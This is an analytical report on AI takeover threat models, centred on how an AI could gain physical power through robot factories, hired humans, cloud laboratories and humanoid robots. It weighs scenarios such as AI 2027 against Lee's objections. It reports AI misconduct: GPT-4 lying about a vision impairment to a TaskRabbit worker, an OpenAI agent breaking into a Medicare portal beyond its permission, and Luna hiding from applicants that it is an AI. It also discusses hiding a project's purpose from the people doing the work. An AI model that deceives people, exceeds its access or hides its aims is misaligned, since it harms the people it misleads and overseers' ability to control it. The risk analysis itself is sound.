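The attack comes about two and a half years after people lose their last plausible chance to control the AI. For part of that time they could still have physically stopped it, but those with the authority to do so saw no reason to. Agent-5's influence over governments doesn't come from robots. The robots protect it if people change their minds, and eventually let it do without people.

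### How the zones grow so fast

The zones make robots this quickly by converting existing factories, as the United States converted car plants to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a million superintelligent AIs could organise the conversion about five times as fast. They suppose that the robot economy would double in about a year if it were entirely on its own, and faster while it could still buy from the human economy.

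The one-year figure rests partly on a rough calculation in the notes. Tesla's factory in Shanghai makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The notes estimate the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It is probably lighter, because it is a low building. The factory therefore produces its own weight in cars in under five months. A robot economy that doubled in a year would be growing more slowly than that.

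But a car factory doesn't make another car factory. It buys steel, batteries, chips and machine tools from other companies, which have their own suppliers. A robot economy that could survive alone would have to reproduce the whole chain, including machines that are much harder to make, ton for ton, than a car. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that the robots would at first depend heavily on supplies from the human economy. The calculation makes rapid growth in the number of robots more plausible, but it is weak evidence about how soon they could do without human suppliers.

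### What the 2026 grading could test

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, the graded topic closest to physical production. The grading couldn't test the robot build-up, because that doesn't begin until 2028.

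Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the graders estimated that the rapid improvement the story places in 2027 would instead run from about mid-2028 to mid-2030, ending two and a half years late. If all later events were delayed by the same amount, the zones would reach a million robots a month in about mid-2031, and the attack would come around the end of 2032.

That adjustment assumes that factories would keep to the original schedule once AI was capable enough, and the evidence from 2025 is not relevant to that assumption. Kokotajlo's record on factories is also poor, since his 2021 story had new chip plants arriving too early. He could reply that human managers built those plants, whereas superintelligent AIs run the zones in *AI 2027*, but nobody can check that reply yet.

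### Living factories, and robots that arrive early

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect AI to get much of its physical power from biology rather than from converted car plants. The middle chapters of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tell a story in which a rogue AI outwits billions of people. Lee's review in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, quotes the book's description of trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI with a deep enough understanding of biochemistry could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to learn how to design new forms of life.

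This is close to Yudkowsky's older nanotechnology shortcut but starts with living cells, and it would also shorten the time the AI depends on people. Lee says Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's control over the physical world to grow enormously in months. In *AI 2027*, the AI needs human workers for much longer, and the factories are built in plain view.

Lee finds a tension within the book. Its early chapters argue that some systems, including the products of evolution, are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail. If so, an AI that designed a living factory would have to test it, and experiments are slow and often fail. This is a good objection to the claim that an AI could build one in a week, but a weaker objection to the claim that it could build one at all. An engineer who can't predict what evolution will produce may still be able to modify an existing organism.

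In another recent scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), robots are common before AI becomes superhuman. By 2028, machines pick up and place objects throughout factories. By 2030, household robots are about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's taxis were in 2025, and by 2032 robots do several basic service jobs. AI then surpasses the best human programmers, and the story splits into separate branches.

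If software improves very quickly from there, the United States loses control of its AI within months. The AI is fond of people and leaves them on Earth, but it soon forgets about them and expands into space. About a century later, its values have changed, and it throws people out of the solar system. The AI fights no war against humanity and doesn't need to replace its workers in a hurry.

If software improves more slowly, China gets ahead, largely because it makes more robots and uses them to produce more chips. It wins a war fought mostly with drones and robots and keeps control of its AI. So robot production decides which country wins, but whether people stay in charge depends more on how fast software improves. Since robots are already widespread by 2032, the story can't show whether the AI in the faster version could have taken over without them.

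romeo wrote the scenario in three days and has since changed some of the details. One is the idea that robots would get most of their training in simulated worlds generated by AI, which romeo now considers less likely than several alternatives, such as paying people to do physical tasks while wearing cameras and sensors.

### Lee's case that takeover is remote

Lee accepts that an AI would need physical resources and sees this as a strong reason not to fear a takeover. In an earlier essay for Understanding AI, he wrote that nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He added that few if any robots were agile enough to repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers.

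One reader asked about Karnofsky's argument that AIs could earn money and hire people. Lee replied that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers couldn't raise an army just by hiring people and building factories for killer robots. A large factory needs a permit in most developed countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The staff would work out what they were making, and some would report it. On a remote island, the AI would first need to build ports and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. The AI could spread the work across many small workshops, but those couldn't make the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

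In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Lee adds that intelligence has rarely been enough to give people power. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but politicians stayed in charge because they controlled the resources that made the scientists' ideas useful. He also expects rival companies to have AI of similar ability within months, so people facing a rogue AI could ask other AIs for help.

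Lee's reply works well against an AI that tries to build an army in secret, but much less well against the build-up in *AI 2027*, where governments waive the permits and the workers know they are building robots. Rival AIs don't help in that story either, because the Chinese AI, the only one that really understands what Agent-5 is doing, makes a deal with Agent-5.

Lee largely conceded this point. When another reader described a future in which AI gradually took over weapons and communications, he agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He answered that they shouldn't put it in charge of weapons and key infrastructure. His confidence therefore depends partly on people's restraint, and he admitted they might lack the foresight and discipline for it.

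One of his readers suggested that restraint could mean banning humanoid robots and others with human-like dexterity. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site human operator, who might control up to ten repair robots, so that nobody could run them over the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors could easily see whether a robot had capable hands, but would find a hidden wireless connection much harder to detect.

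### Kokotajlo's case that people would supply the robots

Kokotajlo draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In an interview recorded in September 2025, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. Besides humanoids, it would want mining robots, construction robots and machine tools. The first country or company to do this would gain huge economic and military advantages, so the shortage of robots would be a reason to build them.

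Kokotajlo would expect the company to hire millions of people at first. They wouldn't need to know anything about construction, because an AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part went. He also thought existing robots might do much more if a superintelligent AI controlled them. His example was Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, welding while connected to a data centre. He thought AI would learn to operate robots very quickly, but that making enough of them would take longer.

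He and Lee disagree partly about how much intelligence can speed up physical work. In a discussion of another of Lee's essays on Understanding AI, one commenter pointed out that a million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A critic answered that engineers use existing measurements and good models to get a skyscraper right without first building several that collapse. Those measurements and models help most with familiar work, such as converting a car plant.

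They also disagree about what people would choose to do. Lee's killer-robot factory fails because officials and workers are suspicious, while Kokotajlo's factories succeed because politicians want to beat a rival country and workers want the wages. Both could be right about how an AI would fare in the circumstances the other describes.

Cotra suggests using the dependence argument to look for warning signs, because an AI that tried to take over in the near future would have to move towards self-sufficiency. Watching for such moves might expose a secret factory. In *AI 2027*, though, moving towards self-sufficiency is official policy in both the United States and China, so inspectors would also have to judge whether publicly known factories were making people dispensable.

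## What software can do through people and connected equipment

Until AI has robot factories, it can act on the physical world only through people and machines already connected to a network. The four views about robots differ first on how much an AI can do this way. Lee's confidence looks justified for now if it can do very little, but an AI that can do a lot might make much of its progress towards power before it needs robots.

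Real tests have replaced some of the guesswork. In nearly all of them, people chose the AI's goal, paid its expenses and were ready to correct it. The tests are therefore better evidence of what AI can do with its owners' support than of what it could do against their wishes.

### Hiring strangers

The best-known case is from early 2023, before OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could gather resources for itself. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

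OpenAI described the exchange in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and it soon became famous. It is good evidence that a model could deceive a stranger into doing a small favour. But it is weak evidence that a model could organise anything, because the researchers had set the goal, one of them had to relay the messages since GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser by itself, and the worker's job was entirely digital.

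AI agents can now hire people directly for physical tasks through RentAHuman, a website that launched on 1 February 2026. People list their skills and location, and an agent searches the listings through a software interface, assigns a job and pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reported nearly 600,000 registered workers.

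Jobs have been much scarcer than workers. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports an early count of 70 connected agents and more than 70,000 registered people, only 83 of whom had visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office drew 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

The company's later profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, lists more serious uses, including an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies. In these cases, businesses supply the goal and the money, and the agent hires the workers. Some workers record themselves doing household chores to provide training data for robots, so people are already being paid for work that could make AI less dependent on people.

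### An AI that manages a shop

Running a business is a harder test than hiring someone for an errand, because it requires coordinating many small jobs over months. In 2025 Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran the shop. It lost money at first and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

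With newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic set the goal, and Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when Claudius made bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 US law, and it offered a person who reported thefts a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

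People did most of the manipulating in these shops, unlike in Bostrom's story, where a superintelligence manipulates people. One employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won an election to become the shop's chief executive. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters testing a similar machine in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock.

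In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, and held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna also arranged rubbish collection and a security system.

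Luna used money and an internet connection to set up a working shop with shelves, goods and staff, but it had help with the parts that require a legal person. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) that people signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

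The shop has done badly as a business. After about five months Luna had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales had brought in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same. So the shop can have spent at most about $60,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500, which together with the AI would leave almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills separately.

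Luna also makes mistakes that a human manager probably wouldn't. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to decorate the shopfront, and it lost the staff rota the day after opening. When one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, Luna took no decisive action for months because it had lost track of its own attendance policy. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

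Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks people when tools break or the strategy is unclear. The Next Web says that every decision of consequence has followed a human prompt. Both may be right if decisions such as ordering greeting cards don't count as consequential. Felix, one of the clerks, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview quoted by Slashdot that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Another clerk, Kaia Rivera, said in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

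In June two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. A clerk was in the shop but had no authority to take payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

The experiment may understate what AI could do as a manager. Reporters are more likely to mention the 999 spare toilet covers than a hundred sensible orders, and Andon Labs never expected a profit. Some of the weakness may also come from training. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems arose because its models learn to be helpful, so they do business like a friend who wants to be nice. According to etailment, Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. But a newer model has not fixed everything. When an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late in July, Luna was using Claude Fable 5 and recorded the delay as no issue.

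Andon Labs has had similar trouble in Stockholm, where its agent Mona runs a café. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas display Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

### Programming a robot dog

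AI has improved much faster at using a machine that someone else has built and plugged in. In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. One team could use Claude and the other couldn't. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long and completed more of the tasks. At that point Claude couldn't do the job alone, and got stuck connecting to the robot.

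By June 2026 Claude could do most of the work alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports three trials in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the programming tasks. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Anthropic set the goal and supplied the robot. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction, approved each command and told the model when to go on to the next task.

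Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering by hand had fetched it after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and correct the next push. The human teams' programs had also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked.

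Ilie and colleagues add that AI has not solved robotics. None of the tasks involved low-level control of the robot's movements. The model did well at connecting to cameras and sensors, writing a control program and detecting a ball, which is mostly ordinary software work. An AI that gained access to robots, with permission or by hijacking them, might therefore need very little time to learn to operate them, but their hardware and movement software would still limit how well they moved.

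### A laboratory that takes instructions

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI sends orders to commercial laboratories. OpenAI has since done something similar for a benign purpose. In work published in February 2026, it connected its model GPT-5 to a "cloud laboratory" owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments sent as software instructions. The goal was a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid mixture without living cells.

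The two companies chose the goal and provided the equipment. GPT-5 had internet access, a computer for data analysis, the results of earlier rounds and a paper describing the best existing method, according to ManufacturingTomorrow. It analysed the data, formed a hypothesis and sent designs for the next experiments to the laboratory. Machines then handled the liquids, kept the mixtures at the right temperature, measured how brightly the protein glowed and returned the data, according to R&D World.

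The system tested more than 36,000 different reactions in six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the resulting recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the best previous one and produced 27% more protein per litre. R&D World describes the human intervention as minimal. If gu-log's blog post *GPT-5 Becomes a Lab Scientist* (2026) is right, people still carried bottles of chemicals and loaded the plates that hold the samples.

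This is probably the strongest evidence so far that an AI can direct useful physical work without a body. But the problem suited the AI unusually well, because each reaction was small, the robots could run thousands of them, and the brightness of the protein gave a clear score. The six rounds still took six months. Yudkowsky imagined that molecular machines, which would be far harder to make, would take about a week.

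Ginkgo also knew who its customer was. An AI acting in secret would need a laboratory that accepted its orders without asking too much about them. The research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, by multipliercg, suggests that a system able to operate a biological laboratory by itself might already pose a catastrophic risk. If so, an automated laboratory's checks on its customers matter a great deal, because few human technicians would be there to notice a suspicious experiment.

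### People with earpieces

Where there are no laboratory robots, people could do the physical work for an AI. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, described a "really scary future" in which AI can do everything except physical tasks, and people wear earphones and camera glasses while an AI tells them what to do. Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to “meat robots”* reports that Bricken called these people "human meat robots". His colleague Sholto Douglas immediately added that AIs wouldn't necessarily want this. Cotra and Lee discussed the same arrangement, and the builders in *AI 2027* work this way.

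The idea is plausible because it combines the AI's existing expertise with the worker's sight, balance and manual skill. If a power supply failed in a data centre, someone who had never opened a server could point a camera at it, hear which cable to unplug and which screws to loosen, and fit the replacement. The AI could direct thousands of people at once, using the cameras to check each step and help it catch sabotage.

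An earpiece would replace much of the worker's training and most of the supervisor's job, but it wouldn't replace practice. Someone who hears perfect instructions for welding a pipe will still make a poor weld the first time, because much of the skill is physical. An earpiece also wouldn't make people stronger, let them work without sleep, or increase their number. The AI would still depend on people being willing to keep listening.

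Andon Market already has a crude version of this arrangement. Luna monitors the shop through cameras and photographs and sends instructions to the staff. It has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Felix to remove it. Felix also ignores some requests to check things in the back room, because going there would leave the shop floor unattended. Better vision would prevent the coaster mistake. It is harder to know whether people would obey better instructions more often, since Felix had a sensible reason for ignoring the back-room requests.

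### A digital break-in

In all these experiments, somebody gave the AI permission to act. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent went beyond its permission and gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

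OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Nobody in Australia had agreed to the intrusion, and OpenAI said that its models took actions it did not intend. Nobody stopped the agent at the time, and the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

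The effects were digital, and the agent controlled no physical equipment. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. There is no sign that the agent was seeking power, and it seems to have been looking for answers to the questions it had been given. But the case suggests that an agent can reach systems it has no permission to use. An agent might also break into a system that controls machinery, which could have physical effects.

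### What the helpers would have to know

None of this shows that people would knowingly help an AI take over. Luna's staff do legal work for a human company that guarantees their wages, and they can complain to a person if Luna treats them badly. Someone willing to stock shelves on those terms might refuse to guard an illegal server site, or might call the police. multipliercg argues that the most dangerous physical actions usually require several people to agree, and any of them could refuse.

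Some people do act for AIs out of conviction. multipliercg mentions several cases in which people came to believe an AI was sentient, became attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. Such a person might be the single accomplice that Bostrom's AI needs, but devotion would be a poor basis for running a data centre or a weapons factory, which needs many reliable workers with particular skills. An operation of that size would also be hard to hide, as Lee argues.

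The usual reply is that helpers, like the Omegas' employees, need not know the purpose of their work. They may not even know they are working for an AI. Luna's job advertisements did not mention that it was an AI because it thought this would put off good applicants, though it told at least one interviewee who remarked that its camera was off.

This reply works well for errands, but people who don't know what a project is for are less able to correct its mistakes. Mona's baristas could correct the egg order because they knew they worked in a café with no stove. Workers who each saw one innocent-looking piece of a secret project couldn't tell when a piece was wrong. The AI would have to catch nearly all the mistakes itself while keeping track of everyone's cover story, which an agent that forgets its own attendance policy isn't ready to do.

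Agents may well get better at this kind of work, and would then need less correction from people who understand the plan. Records of their purchases and messages could still expose them, but only if someone checked. Andon Labs monitors Luna closely because the shop is an experiment. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months later, from the company whose agent had done it.

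## What humanoid robots can do

An AI with enough robots of its own wouldn't have to hire strangers or worry about their loyalty. Humanoid robots look especially useful because they could use the same stairs, tools and control panels as people. Companies now make humanoids by the tens of thousands, but few do work that would keep an AI running.

### Who makes them and what they cost

Engineers have built humanoids since the early 1970s, but mass production is recent. The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that companies made fewer than 2,000 in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*). Shipment figures for 2025 are lower. Omdia expected about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026), and IDC's figure was around 18,000, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026).

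*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 for the same six months, and a third firm estimated 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The counts probably differ partly because the firms don't agree on what a humanoid is, as some of the machines have wheels instead of legs.

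Nearly all of these robots come from China. Counterpoint Research credits AgiBot, of Shanghai, with about 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree, of Hangzhou, with more than 7,000. The best-known American makers, Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics, ship far fewer, according to WAM. Companies' own figures don't always match the analysts'. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but Omdia counted 4,200.

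Humanoid robot prices vary about tenfold. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, lists Unitree's G1 at $13,500, 1X's Neo at $20,000 or $500 a month, and Figure's robot at $130,000. IDC put the industry's 2025 revenue at about $440 million, which works out at roughly $24,000 a robot. Many of the robots are small. Only about 1,300 of the 5,200 that IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size.

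Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). That is about 30 times the number of humanoids shipped in 2025. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint on every car.

### Shipped robots and working robots

Counterpoint Research estimates that in the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoid robots went into entertainment, research or the production of training data. About 19% greeted or served customers. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, which together would be about 4,000 robots.

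The firm that WAM cites says instead that "industrial and commercial applications" accounted for more than 70%. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because a robot rented to dance at a shopping centre is arguably in commercial use. However, its dancing is weak evidence that it could repair a pump.

A robot in a factory may not be doing a worker's job either. Wang found that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, and that most of the projects using them were small trials. Funding for most of these projects came from government subsidies, strategic investments and ties between suppliers. Interact Analysis expects humanoids to become commercially worthwhile in many industries only after 2032.

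AgiBot has since put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and UBTECH, another Chinese maker, has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Counterpoint Research expects more trials to turn into regular use in the second half of the year.

### From a picture to a movement

The software behind most of the recent progress is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review 89 works on these models and related systems. A typical one works like this:

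1. Cameras on the robot take pictures. The model divides each picture into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers.
2. The model converts the instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into similar lists. It also receives the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. A vision-language model combines all this. It has already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can recognise a cup and a sink.
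4. Another part of the network uses the result to produce a "chunk", a short series of future movements.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk while its cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that controls a simulated two-armed robot on wheels. The model outputs movements in chunks of 30, and each chunk covers one second. Each movement consists of 21 numbers, which control the base, torso, arms and grippers. Chunks help because a large network may produce only a few outputs a second, while motors need tens of commands a second. They also reduce the build-up of small errors.

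Leading models mostly produce their chunks by a method called flow matching. During training, a computer mixes random noise into a movement that a person demonstrated. If the person turned a joint to 10 degrees and the noise is 50 degrees, an equal mix is 30. The network receives the 30, the pictures and the instruction, and has to estimate the noise minus the real movement, which is 40. Because the mix is half noise, subtracting half of 40 from 30 gives the 10 degrees the person demonstrated.

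The mixed value is *tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*, where *a* is the real movement, *ε* is the noise and *t* is the share of noise. The network estimates *ε* − *a*. When the robot is working, nobody has demonstrated the right movement, so the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, making a new estimate at each step, until it has a usable movement.

### Teaching by remote control, video and practice

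Robots are usually taught by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts a neural network until it gives similar commands in similar situations. Collecting the examples is slow because somebody has to perform each one on a real robot.

Videos of people are much easier to collect, but they don't include any robot commands. One solution is to train a network to describe the change between consecutive frames in a short code, and a small second network to translate these codes into a particular robot's movements. NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of first-person video to train a recent version of GR00T, its model for humanoids. Simulation supplies more examples. Qwen-VLA's training included 7.2 million simulated movement sequences.

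Robots can also learn from their own attempts. A method called RECAP uses one network to estimate how well a task is going, then labels each action in training by how much better or worse it turned out than expected. This lets the robot learn from its failures as well as from good examples. In tests that included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the rate of work on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

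### From RT-2 to π0.7

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was the first model of this kind. It treated movements as if they were words, so a model that had learned to write could also learn to control a robot arm. Its web training helped it follow instructions about things missing from its robot training. But writing out movements as words was slow and too coarse for fast, delicate work.

π0, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, added a separate "action expert" that used flow matching. It trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In 2025 its successor, π0.5, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though Physical Intelligence acknowledged that it didn't always succeed on the first try. Tests showed that examples from other robots and other places were important for this. Material from the web mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its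 effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. It combines a language model that has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with an action expert that has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can do many tasks as well as versions trained specially for them. It has also used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which it had no examples of folding. The company describes these results as the first signs that a robot model can recombine its skills to solve new problems. Since October, customers have been able to test the company's latest models on their own robots.

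Such results matter because robot models can be fragile. Kadam and Parsa found evidence that some models with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene. A different camera angle or starting position usually causes more trouble than different lighting or a new background, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026).

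### Fourteen tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded autonomous robots on 14 tasks. For each task they considered the best robot of any shape, so the grades may overstate what humanoids can do.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse items; moving around underwater |
| Pilot projects | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
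| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Neither of the tasks in full commercial use needs a humanoid. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan is an arm fixed in one place, and the underwater vehicles have no arms or legs. Moving around, as Waymo's cars do, is easier for a robot than handling objects, because it can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass.

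The low grades reflect a lack of basic skills as well as poor reliability. The closest any robot came to assembling furniture was positioning one kind of plank while a person drove all the screws. Apart from specialised kitchen machines, no robot had tried to cook pasta or make a salad.

Performance also drops quickly when a task gets less uniform. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. In three months, the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers, who accepted 99% of them. Towels are probably close to ideal for a robot because they are nearly identical and small creases rarely matter.

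The robotics company Figure published an hour of unedited video of a humanoid sorting packages with about 95% accuracy, roughly four times slower than an average worker. At that speed it could do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day, so slowness alone needn't rule it out. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims a better result on its own production line, where humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. This is impressive because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag, but it is only one job, in a place the company can arrange to suit the robot.

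Remote control makes some demonstrations harder to judge. Rivière and Denain thought 1X's video of Neo watering plants didn't show an autonomous robot. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for six months, but people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations. Wang expects most humanoids in the near future to be semi-autonomous, with people or fixed rules controlling some tasks.

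### A hundred simulated chores

In the more recent BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated robot attempts 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) describes it as a test of reasoning, navigation and two-handed manipulation in whole houses. The robot has wheels, two arms and simple grippers, and entrants can train it on 20,000 demonstrations totalling about 1,950 hours.

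Larchenko and colleagues came ninth with an entry that fully completed 27.3% of its attempts. A failed attempt can earn credit for the share of its goals the robot achieved, and the entry averaged 0.446 out of 1 on this measure. Their vision-language-action model alone averaged 0.392. It scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on 8.

For 14 of the tasks their own model was bad at, the team let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the robot by writing short programs. Astra first practised on other versions of the same tasks, where it could save the scene, try again and study human demonstrations. It wrote notes for itself, but the team did not retrain it. In the test itself, Astra used pictures and distance measurements to choose where to move, and ordinary control software worked out the joint movements.

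Astra averaged 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the robot model. But it ran about 17 times slower than real time, with the simulation paused while it computed, and each attempt cost tens of dollars. Conditions in a real kitchen would keep changing during those pauses, though many repairs could be done that slowly.

General models showed a similar pattern in tests at Anthropic. They mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

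### The case that software and data are the problem

Some researchers think today's robot bodies could do far more with better control. The BEHAVIOR result supports this view, since changing the controller raised the same simulated robot's score sixfold. A commenter on Inference Magazine made another point in its favor, that people can do useful housework by operating a robot remotely.

Robot models are also trained with relatively little computing. Epoch AI found that in August 2025 the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much as the leading models in other fields. Even that figure includes the language and image training of the models they were built on. The largest training effort on robotics alone used about 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the language model Grok 4 used around 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as many.

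Epoch AI suspects that scarce data, and perhaps hardware, limit robots more than computing power does. It points out that some of the companies with the best robot models also train much larger language models, so they could have used more computing power on robots if it had helped. If the data and hardware limits eased, these companies could quickly use the computing power they already have, and robots might improve fast.

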